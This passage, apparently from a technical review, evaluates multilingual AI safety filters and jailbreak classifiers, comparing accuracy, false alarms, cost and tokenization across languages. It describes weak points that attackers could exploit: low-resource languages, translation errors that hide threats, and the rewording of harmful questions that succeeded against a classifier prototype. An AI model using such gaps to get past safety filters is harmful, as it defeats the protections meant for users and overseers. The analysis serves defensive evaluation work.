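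Transfer to languages with less text also looks good at first. In 11 such languages, from Galician to Hausa, the larger version averaged between 82.6% and 86.3%. The smaller version varied more and fell to 77.7% in Thai.

Both versions of CREST have trouble separating harmful requests from similar harmless ones, even in English, which these averages don't show. Some of the six collections, such as HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so they cannot be used to measure false alarms. Half of JailbreakBench consists of harmless requests on similar subjects. A filter that blocked everything would score 66.7% on it, if Bansal and Mishra used both halves, as their results suggest. The smaller CREST scored 70.4% on JailbreakBench in English and 62.4% in Thai, and the larger one scored 78.1% and 68.6%.

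Bansal and Mishra tested how much it matters that languages are related by training separate filters on Hindi, on Chinese and on both:

| Training language | Languages grouped with Hindi | Languages grouped with Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Chinese | 82.7% | 85.8% |
| Both | 87.6% | 87.4% |

Training on a related language helped more than training on an unrelated one, by about 4 percentage points in one group and less than 1 in the other. The unrelated language still transferred well, and training on both gave the best results in every case. Bansal and Mishra did not compare their 13 languages with 13 chosen at random, so the benefit of the clustering is uncertain. A simpler explanation of the table is that XLM-R already represents many languages in similar ways, and that any reasonable mixture of training languages would benefit from this.

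Training directly on a rare language did not clearly beat transfer from another language. On Sindhi prompts, a filter trained on Sindhi scored 85.6% and one trained on Hindi scored 86.1%. On Assamese, direct training was ahead by 0.7 points. This suggests that a developer whose filter covers English and French could cover many more languages by adding a few to the training data. That depends on the base model having been trained on those languages, so a filter built on an English model would not get the same benefit.

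### Translating prompts before classifying them

A company that already has a good English classifier can put a translator in front of it. The classifier then needs no new training, and the company can improve the translator separately.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), from a team led by researchers at Meta, compared classifying toxic comments directly in 17 languages with translating them into English first. Unlike most studies of filters, it used only text that people had written and labelled. Translating first gave the higher AUC in 13 of 16 languages when nobody had already trained a classifier on similar text in the same language, but in only three of seven when such a classifier existed.

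The count of 13 out of 16 somewhat overstates translation's advantage, because the best result tends to be higher when there are more attempts. For each language, the team took the best result from up to 16 combinations of four translators and the available English classifiers. It compared this with the result from the best direct classifier, and Thai and Tamil each had only one. When the team used the same multilingual classifier on both sides, translation still won in 12 of the 16 languages, so its advantage did not come only from having more options to choose from.

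A small comparison in Bansal and Mishra's results supports this. They ran CREST on IndicSafe, a collection in Indian languages with labels that reflect local norms, and on an English translation of it. The larger version of CREST scored 81.8% on the original and 84.9% on the translation. A larger version of PolyGuard scored 91.4% on the translation, so on this collection a strong filter did better with English text than CREST did with the original.

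Translation errors can make a filter miss harmful prompts or flag harmless ones. The French verb "descendre" usually means to go down, but in slang it can mean to shoot someone dead. A translator that always uses the usual meaning can hide a threat from the English classifier, while one that wrongly uses the slang meaning can turn a remark about an escalator into a threat. When an error hides the harm, the product is exposed only if the model behind the filter interprets the original better than the translator does. Wei and colleagues describe this mismatch, and here the translator is the weaker system.

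For *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) trained a model to translate 132 languages into English and a separate 3-billion-parameter classifier to judge the translations. They tested the system on 500 texts written by a language model, mostly answers rather than prompts, and on Google's translations of them into every language.

Because the texts are the same, the difference between English and the other languages comes almost entirely from translation. Accuracy was 97.2% in English and 70.4% on average elsewhere. Labelling every text unsafe would have been right about 55% of the time. The errors went both ways:

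| | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4% | 1% |
| Other languages | 35% | 23% |

Upadhayay and Behzadan trace the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. Their translator began with about 50 languages, and they suspect that adding more than 80 others on limited data made it worse at all of them. French, one of the original languages, did badly:

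| Language | X-Guard accuracy | Llama Guard 3 (8B) accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

This ranking is odd because translation in *Translate, then Detect* helped most in languages with plenty of text and good translators, which should favour French over Hindi. X-Guard's French result therefore looks like a fault in one translator, which an ordinary commercial service might well avoid. The comparison also slightly favours X-Guard because a jury of other models labelled both its training data and the test texts, so X-Guard, unlike Llama Guard, had been trained on the jury's standards.

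Upadhayay and Behzadan also tested X-Guard on 100 prompts, half of them safe, that combine questions in several languages. X-Guard separates the questions, then translates them one at a time. It classified 83% of the prompts correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard. The system includes a routine to recognise this format, so the result may not extend to prompts that switch languages in the middle of a sentence.

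A language model used as a translator may also refuse to translate a harmful prompt if it has had safety training, leaving the classifier with no translation to check. The Meta-led team reduced refusals by training a model further on translation, but this sometimes made toxicity detection less accurate in languages with little available text. A filter could instead treat a refusal as a warning sign, but it would then also flag harmless prompts that the translator refuses.

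### The 99.98% result

*Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest scores. Its system translates each prompt into English, then scores it in three ways. It compares the prompt's embedding with stored harmful and harmless examples, runs a trained classifier, and asks a general language model whether the text implies harmful intent. The system uses a weighted sum of the three scores to decide whether to block the prompt, and people review uncertain cases.

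The reported accuracy is 99.98%, with one missed attack in 24,145 and seven false alarms, some from innocent terms such as "bomb calorimeter". In French, the system caught 98.7% of attacks in tests with GPT-4o and 98.1% with Claude 3 Opus, and wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless prompts.

Several of these numbers cannot all be right:

- The main collection has about 28,000 prompts, and Hasan and colleagues say that they kept 15% for testing. That is roughly 4,200, far fewer than 24,145, so the test may have included training prompts.
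- They describe a second collection as reserved for testing, but also list it among the classifier's training data.
- On a set of 100 harmful prompts, they report that 0.007% got through. The smallest possible figure above zero is 1%.
- The whole system supposedly takes 47 milliseconds per prompt. One of its three components takes 385 milliseconds when they test it alone.

The results by language have a similar problem. In English, the system caught 99.5% of attacks when used with Claude 3 Opus and 96.5% with Mistral 7B. A filter that checks prompts before they reach the model should catch the same attacks whichever model is used. Hasan and colleagues may have used different prompts for each model, but they do not say so. Until someone repeats the work, the French figures are weak evidence that translating prompts first can make a filter nearly perfect.

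### Large open classifiers in French

Qwen3Guard is a family of open classifiers from the Chinese company Alibaba, in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It has a third label, "controversial", for texts on which reasonable policies differ. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode that treats these texts as unsafe and a loose mode that treats them as safe, so a company can change how much the filter blocks without retraining it. The report's averages use whichever mode did better on each test. A company has to choose one mode in advance, so it can expect slightly lower scores.

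*OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives separate F1 scores for French on RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic prompts:

| Filter | English | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B, strict) | 92.1% | 90.8% | 88.4% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 93.9% | 74.8% | 17.3% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 75.8% | 68.9% | 50.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.0% | 49.4% | 46.6% |

WildGuard, whose training data is in English, scores highest of the four in English but loses 19 points in French and nearly all of its score in Arabic. Qwen3Guard loses just over one point in French. Llama Guard loses even less, but only because its English score is already so low. It probably scores low on this test because it uses a different definition of harm, which a developer could not fix by adding languages.

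Model size mattered more in languages with less text. The smallest Qwen3Guard scored 87.3% in French, only 3.5 points below the 4-billion-parameter version, but it trailed by about 11 points on the test's less common languages. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters brought no gain. These are good results for French, but they concern toxic language. A jailbreak can be polite, so a classifier with an F1 score of 91% on RTP-LX may catch a smaller or larger share of jailbreaks.

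### Machine-translated tests and native writing

In both the training and test sets for these filters, most of the non-English text was machine-translated from English. Machine translations have distinctive patterns, such as stiff word order and the same rendering of a phrase every time. A classifier can learn to recognise attacks partly by these patterns, which a request written directly in German will not have.

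| Filter | Source of the test prompts | Languages left out of training | Text written by native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLJailDe | Same collection as training | Ten, in separate runs | None |
| SEALGuard | Same collections and translator as training | None | None |
| CREST | One of six collections shared with training | French, Italian, Portuguese and 11 with less text | Two collections |
| X-Guard | Same kind of text and translator as training | None | None |
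| Sentra-Guard | Same collection as training, plus outside ones | Not stated | None |

MLJailDe's test is better than the table suggests in one respect, because the detector could not rely on a single translator's habits. A language model translated the training prompts, while Google Translate and human checkers produced the test prompts. But the jailbreaks in both sets came from the same English collection, and jailbreaks that circulate online often share long stretches of text. A detector can learn to recognize these shared templates by their length and layout, which survive translation.

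CREST is the only one of the five with results on untranslated text. Its F1 score on IndicSafe in the original languages was 81.8%, not far below its usual level. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection about harms that depend on local culture, the larger version scored 56.8% and the smaller one 69.4%. Bansal and Mishra present this as a sign of what machine translation misses. But they also ran an English-only filter on the collection, so much of it is presumably in English, and the low scores may reflect unfamiliar subjects more than unfamiliar languages. DuoGuard did worst of the small filters on their English tests but best here, with 76.6%, so their ordinary benchmarks would have been a bad guide for a company whose users write about such subjects.

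Rewording received even less attention than native writing. None of the five papers compares how a filter classifies an attack with how it classifies a paraphrase of the same attack. Hasan and colleagues say their stored examples help with paraphrases but give no separate result. A classifier that covers 100 languages could therefore still change its classification when a user rephrases a sentence in one of them, as the guard models in Pinneri and Louizos's study did in English.

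MLJailDe's procedure could help fill this gap. Every translation that passes its first check comes with a back-translation, an English rewording that has scored at least 4 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning. The researchers use these back-translations to judge the translations but leave them out of the training set. Training on some of them and testing on the rest would show whether the same data can make a filter more robust to rewording as well as translation.

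## Measurements of what broader detection costs

Meta released its Prompt Guard 2 filter in two sizes in 2025, and comparing them gives a rough idea of what extra languages cost. Meta built the larger version on mDeBERTa, a multilingual language model. It built the smaller one on an English model, because no multilingual model of that size was available. Both read up to 512 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). Meta reports these results:

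| | Multilingual model (86M) | Smaller model (22M) |
|---|---|---|
| Time per check | 92.4 ms | 19.3 ms |
| AUC, English | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| AUC, multilingual | 0.995 | 0.942 |
| Recall in English at a 1% false positive rate | 97.5% | 88.7% |

Meta timed both models on an A100, a data-centre processor. Checking a million prompts one after another on one A100 would take about 26 hours with the multilingual model and about 5 hours with the smaller one. The difference per prompt is 73 milliseconds, which few people would notice before an answer that takes several seconds.

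The larger, multilingual model is much better at ranking attacks above harmless prompts outside English. On the multilingual test, it scores a random attack below a random harmless prompt 0.5% of the time, compared with 5.8% for the smaller model. Some of this advantage probably comes from its size, since it is also better in English.

Meta does not report Prompt Guard 2's multilingual recall at a 1% false positive rate, and it cannot be calculated from the AUC. The original Prompt Guard had an English AUC of 0.987 but caught only 21.2% of attacks at that false positive rate. Prompt Guard 2's 97.5% recall in English comes from Meta's private benchmark, and in Shire and Kim's English test the model caught 36.9% of attacks.

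A multilingual vocabulary also takes up memory. The sizes in the names "86M" and "22M" exclude the parameters that store the vocabulary. The smaller model's base has 70.8 million parameters, 49.2 million of them for vocabulary (*Vocabulary-level Memory Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, 2023). The larger model's base, mDeBERTa, has a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens (*DeBERTaV3*, 2021). At 768 parameters per token, that vocabulary adds 192 million parameters to the 86 million, for a total of about 278 million, nearly four times as many as the smaller model.

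A developer can save memory by limiting a model's vocabulary to fewer languages. *Prune or Retrain* (2025) replaced mDeBERTa's vocabulary with an Estonian one, which cut the model's parameters by about 60% but made it substantially worse at recognising names in text. Limiting a filter's vocabulary to English and French would also save memory, but it would make the filter worse at reading other languages.

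Customers of a hosted filter do not have to supply the memory to run it, but they may face other conditions. Amazon, for example, requires Standard tier customers to accept processing in other regions.

### How many blocked prompts are attacks

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 1,000 of which are attacks. With 97.5% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the multilingual Prompt Guard 2 would catch 975 attacks and wrongly block 9,990 harmless prompts. Only about 9% of the prompts it blocked would be attacks. The smaller model would block the same number of harmless prompts and catch 88 fewer attacks.

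The general formula is:

correct share of blocks = pR / [pR + (1 − p)F]

Here p is the share of prompts that are attacks, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. If 0.1% of prompts are attacks and recall is 97.5%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the blocks to be correct. With no change to the filter, about half of the blocks would also be correct if attacks made up 1% of prompts.

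Meta reports recall at only one false positive rate, so other detectors have to illustrate the effect of raising the threshold. One is the injection detector that Jacob and colleagues built. Another comes from Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, who used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify emails. Applying their measured rates to the same million prompts gives:

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Correct share of blocks |
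|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues, lower threshold | 94.8% | 1% | 948 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Jacob and colleagues, higher threshold | 65.3% | 0.1% | 653 | 999 | 40% |
| Claude on emails, before recalibration | 93.8% | 4% | 938 | 39,960 | 2% |
| Claude on emails, after recalibration | 87.5% | 0.8% | 875 | 7,992 | 10% |

The higher threshold in the injection detector lets through about 30 more harmless prompts for each extra attack it misses. Recalibrating the email classifier lets through about 500 more per missed attack. A company might accept these trade-offs in a filter for rude language but not in one for help with weapons.

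Bista and colleagues set their threshold by conformal calibration. In its basic form, this method scores a sample of harmless texts and sets the threshold so that a new harmless text has at most a chosen probability of scoring above it. The guarantee holds only if the new texts resemble the sample, so a threshold set on English prompts carries no guarantee for German ones.

In an embedding-based detector, storing more attacks has much the same effect as lowering the threshold.

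### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of running a filter on real traffic. The filter targets a narrow range of harms, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers at Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of each. They trained one classifier on prompts and another on answers. The answer classifier updates its score with every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

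The prototype would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it far too strict for a product. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, none of the 183 active testers found one method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

For a later version, limited to chemical weapons, the team described many more permitted subjects, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model. They chose the pair of thresholds with the highest recall among those that kept false positives within set limits on three kinds of harmless prompts. One limit allowed the false-positive rate to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points in longer conversations.

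This version reduced the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised computing costs by an estimated 23.7%, based on the number of tokens the classifiers would process and Anthropic's prices. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations, but the increase was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

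The increase is much larger than average for people who ask about chemistry. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of harmless chemistry questions from real conversations, on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one academic test and 26% in a harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same recall.

### Escalating only suspicious exchanges

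Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the cost by running the expensive classifier on only a small part of the traffic. Their final system works as follows:

1. While Claude writes an answer, a small probe that reads its internal states scores the exchange.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues.
3. If it goes above the threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompt and the answer together.
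4. The system combines the two scores and decides whether to block the exchange.

The formula for the last step is:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25. With a blocking threshold of 0, the answer would continue, although the probe alone would have stopped it.

If the first check uses compute c₁, the second uses c₂ and a share q of exchanges goes on to the second, the average compute per exchange is c₁ + qc₂. An earlier version used a small language model for the first check, which needed about a third of the second model's compute and escalated about 10% of exchanges. It therefore averaged 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second model on everything. The probe uses almost no compute, so escalating 5.5% of exchanges brings the average to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the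 earlier version's, which agrees with the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

They compare four designs, with the computing cost of the oldest set at 100%:

| Design | Relative computing cost | Share of queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
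| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added computation for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. It also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first version, based on the 0.38 points measured in 2025. Compared with the older design in the table, the new one uses much less computation but lowers the refusal rate by only about 32%, and two of the other designs refused even fewer queries.

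The new, cheaper system does not seem to be easier to break. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. At the older design's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The tests therefore give only weak evidence that the new system is more robust.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 blocked queries in a million, far fewer than the 9,990 false alarms in the Prompt Guard example. But a filter for a few kinds of weapons can ignore most questions about security, fraud or violence, which a general jailbreak filter has to classify.

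A company that adopts this design for other languages needs a first check that works in all of them. If the probe misses an attack in Swahili, the attack never reaches the more capable classifier. The English-trained probes that Li and colleagues tested on mixed-language prompts did little better than guessing, although errors in the test labels may explain part of that. Customers of a closed model cannot run such a probe. They could use a small external classifier for the first check, but it would also need high recall in every language.

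### Translated and reworded training examples

Sharma and colleagues generated training examples from the constitution. To make them more varied, they translated some into other languages, had a language model paraphrase others and applied known jailbreak techniques, sometimes combining these methods. Classifiers trained with more of these transformations generally had higher recall at the same false positive rate.

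The test prompts also included translations and rewordings. To check that each changed prompt had kept its meaning, the researchers compared a model's answers to the changed and original prompts, and removed the changed prompt if the answers had too little in common. They also tested the filter on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from its training, and the system refused more than 95% of them.

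The main results combine all the languages and techniques, so they do not show the filter's recall in French or how much the translated examples helped. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on data generated the same way, and their main results have no breakdown by language either. The refusal rates are also averages, so they could hide frequent false alarms in a language that few customers use, just as the 0.38 points hid the larger effect on chemistry questions.

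One of the two main strategies in the most successful attempts against the prototype was to reword harmful questions so that they looked innocent. Sharma and colleagues argue that this mostly exploited the scoring system, because many of the answers contained general technical detail and little that would help with a weapon. They do not report recall separately for paraphrases that kept the full meaning.

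Adding translations can make a filter worse in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a prompt classifier trained on 46 languages. In an early training mix, harmless translations made up about 66% of the examples, and the classifier caught fewer harmful prompts in English. The researchers then limited the number of examples from each non-English language and protected the English ones from removal. English examples made up 37% of the final data.

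### Longer token sequences

Filters that read a fixed number of tokens can check less text at a time in some languages than in others. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, counted the tokens in professional translations of the same news articles. French needed 31% to 58% more tokens than English across seven tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). Part of the difference arises because the French text was longer, with 18% more characters than the English. German needed 29% to 56% more tokens than English across the six tokenizers tested.

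Some other languages need many more tokens than English. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) tested 25 combinations of Indian languages and scripts in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*. Hindi needed 1.57 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 4.43 times as many with Qwen2.5's.

If a language needs r times as many tokens as English, a 512-token window holds the equivalent of 512/r English tokens. The last column below shows how many windows a filter needs for a text that is 1,000 tokens long in English.

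| Language and tokenizer | Tokens relative to English | Content of a 512-token window, in English tokens | Windows needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 512 | 2 |
| French, Mistral | 1.31 | 391 | 3 |
| French, Llama 3 | 1.58 | 324 | 4 |
| Hindi, GPT-4o | 1.57 | 326 | 4 |
| Hindi, Qwen2.5 | 4.43 | 116 | 9 |
| Odia, GPT-4o | 5.01 | 102 | 10 |

A language written in the Latin alphabet can still need many more tokens than English. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, found that Yoruba, which uses Latin letters with extra marks, needed 2.37 times as many GPT-4o tokens as English, while Bengali needed 1.56 times as many. Speakers checked the Bengali and Hindi translations but not the Yoruba ones.

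Meta advises developers to split longer prompts and scan the parts in parallel. This adds little delay but takes more computing. It may also cause more false alarms, since one flagged part is enough to block the prompt. If each part had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless prompt would have about a 2% chance of being blocked with two parts and almost 9% with nine. The real increase is probably smaller, because parts of the same prompt tend to get similar scores.

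*HaloGuard 1.0* recommends overlapping windows so that no request is lost at a boundary, but the overlap adds further computation. With 4,096-token windows that start 2,048 tokens apart, a 10,000-token text takes four passes. A French version with 45% more tokens would take seven.

All these ratios come from the tokenizers of chat models, and the ratios for Prompt Guard 2 may differ. Its multilingual version starts from mDeBERTa's large vocabulary, and Meta has modified the tokenizer. In *Prune or Retrain*, an Estonian vocabulary reduced mDeBERTa's tokens per word by about 20%, so the original vocabulary used about 25% more tokens than the Estonian one. Similar figures for French or Hindi would show how much text the 512-token window holds in those languages.

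Developers can reduce the difference in token counts between languages but probably not remove it. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each for one of 97 languages, and still found that some languages needed more tokens than others. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, propose adding tokens to an existing model so that each character it had split into several tokens becomes a single token.

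Specialising a tokenizer in a few languages can make it less efficient in others. Serval's tokenizer, built mainly for English and French, needed 11.5% fewer tokens than Mistral's for French, but 30% more for Spanish and 38% more for German. A filter with this tokenizer would need less compute to run in English and French, but extending it to other languages would take more.

### False alarms by language

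*HaloGuard 1.0* reports how often its classifier, in two sizes, blocks harmless prompts in each group of languages:

| Language group | Harmless blocked, 0.8B | Harmless blocked, 4B | Attacks missed, 0.8B | Harmful share of training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% | 0.3% | 45.4% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 12.7% | 1.0% | 26.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% | 1.4% | 25.4% |
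| Arabic script | 22.9% | 17.8% | 2.0% | 27.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 30.1% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% | 5.8% | 28.7% |

The smaller classifier blocked harmless prompts in Indic languages about three times as often as harmless English ones, and making it five times larger helped only a little. The overall averages in the report match the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a translated test in which Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one. The Indic and Southeast Asian rows, which have the worst results, therefore probably describe only Hindi and Thai.

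The researchers attribute the false alarms to a shortage of harmful training examples, saying that these two groups had the smallest shares. But their data, shown in the last column, include three other groups with smaller shares and far fewer false alarms. Something else must be at least partly responsible, perhaps the quality of the translations.

High error rates in Indian languages may be avoidable. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 score of 0.88 for its filter on users' prompts in 11 languages, with 0.89 in English and little variation between languages. However, languages with similar F1 scores could have different rates of wrongful blocking.

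A company that measures only its overall false positive rate can easily overlook this problem. Suppose 95% of harmless prompts are in English and 5% are in Hindi, and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the English prompts and 3% of the Hindi ones. The overall rate is then 1.1%. But someone who sends 20 harmless prompts a day in Hindi has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm each day, compared with 18% for someone who writes in English.

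The evidence is thinner for dialects. Chua and colleagues found that most filters misread a common Singlish expression as a sign of self-harm, but one expression is not enough to estimate a false positive rate. A good test would run filters on the same harmless messages in a dialect and in the standard language, with speakers of both checking that the meaning stayed the same. There is a similar gap for mixed languages. Every translated example in HaloGuard's training data is in a single language, and the researchers acknowledge that the filter only partly covers mixtures such as Hindi with English.

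### Thresholds and labels for each language

A developer could set a separate threshold for each language so that harmless prompts are equally likely to be blocked in each. HaloGuard has separate thresholds for different categories of harm, but its researchers do not report any by language. Raising the threshold for Hindi would reduce the false alarms, but it would also make the smaller classifier miss more attacks, and that classifier already misses 5.8% of attacks in Hindi, compared with 0.3% in English.

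If a filter is weaker in one language, separate thresholds can equalize either false positive rates or recall across languages, but not both. Equal false positive rates treat honest users alike, but the filter then misses a larger share of attacks in the weaker language, and attackers can choose to use that language. Equal recall removes this advantage for attackers but gives honest users of the weaker language more false alarms. Only a filter that is better at telling attacks from harmless prompts in that language can both catch more attacks and raise fewer false alarms.

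Some filters do not offer an adjustable threshold. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a filter adapted to Taiwan, points out that filters built on language models usually output a verdict and no score. Its researchers recovered a score from the probability of the verdict's first token, but a customer who receives only the verdict cannot do this.

Setting a threshold with conformal calibration also requires at least 99 harmless examples to guarantee a false positive rate of 1%, and at least 999 for 0.1%. Providing the 0.1% guarantee in each of the roughly 80 languages on Amazon's Standard tier list would require about 80,000 examples, and those in each language would have to resemble what its speakers send.

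Measuring false positives takes relatively little labelling when attacks are rare, because native speakers need to read only the prompts that the filter blocks. If it blocks about 100 of 10,000 prompts in a language and nearly all of those are harmless, the true false positive rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. Measuring recall is harder, because someone has to write attacks in the language or check translated ones.

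Published studies rarely report the cost of this work, though the number of institutions behind AfriHate suggests that it is expensive. Automated checks are cheaper but can fail in the languages with the fewest available speakers. In a trial for HaloGuard, a language model rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations of harmful prompts that manual review found to be accurate. The researchers turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Some translations in those languages may therefore have lost their harmful meaning but kept the label "harmful", which would teach the filter to block harmless prompts.
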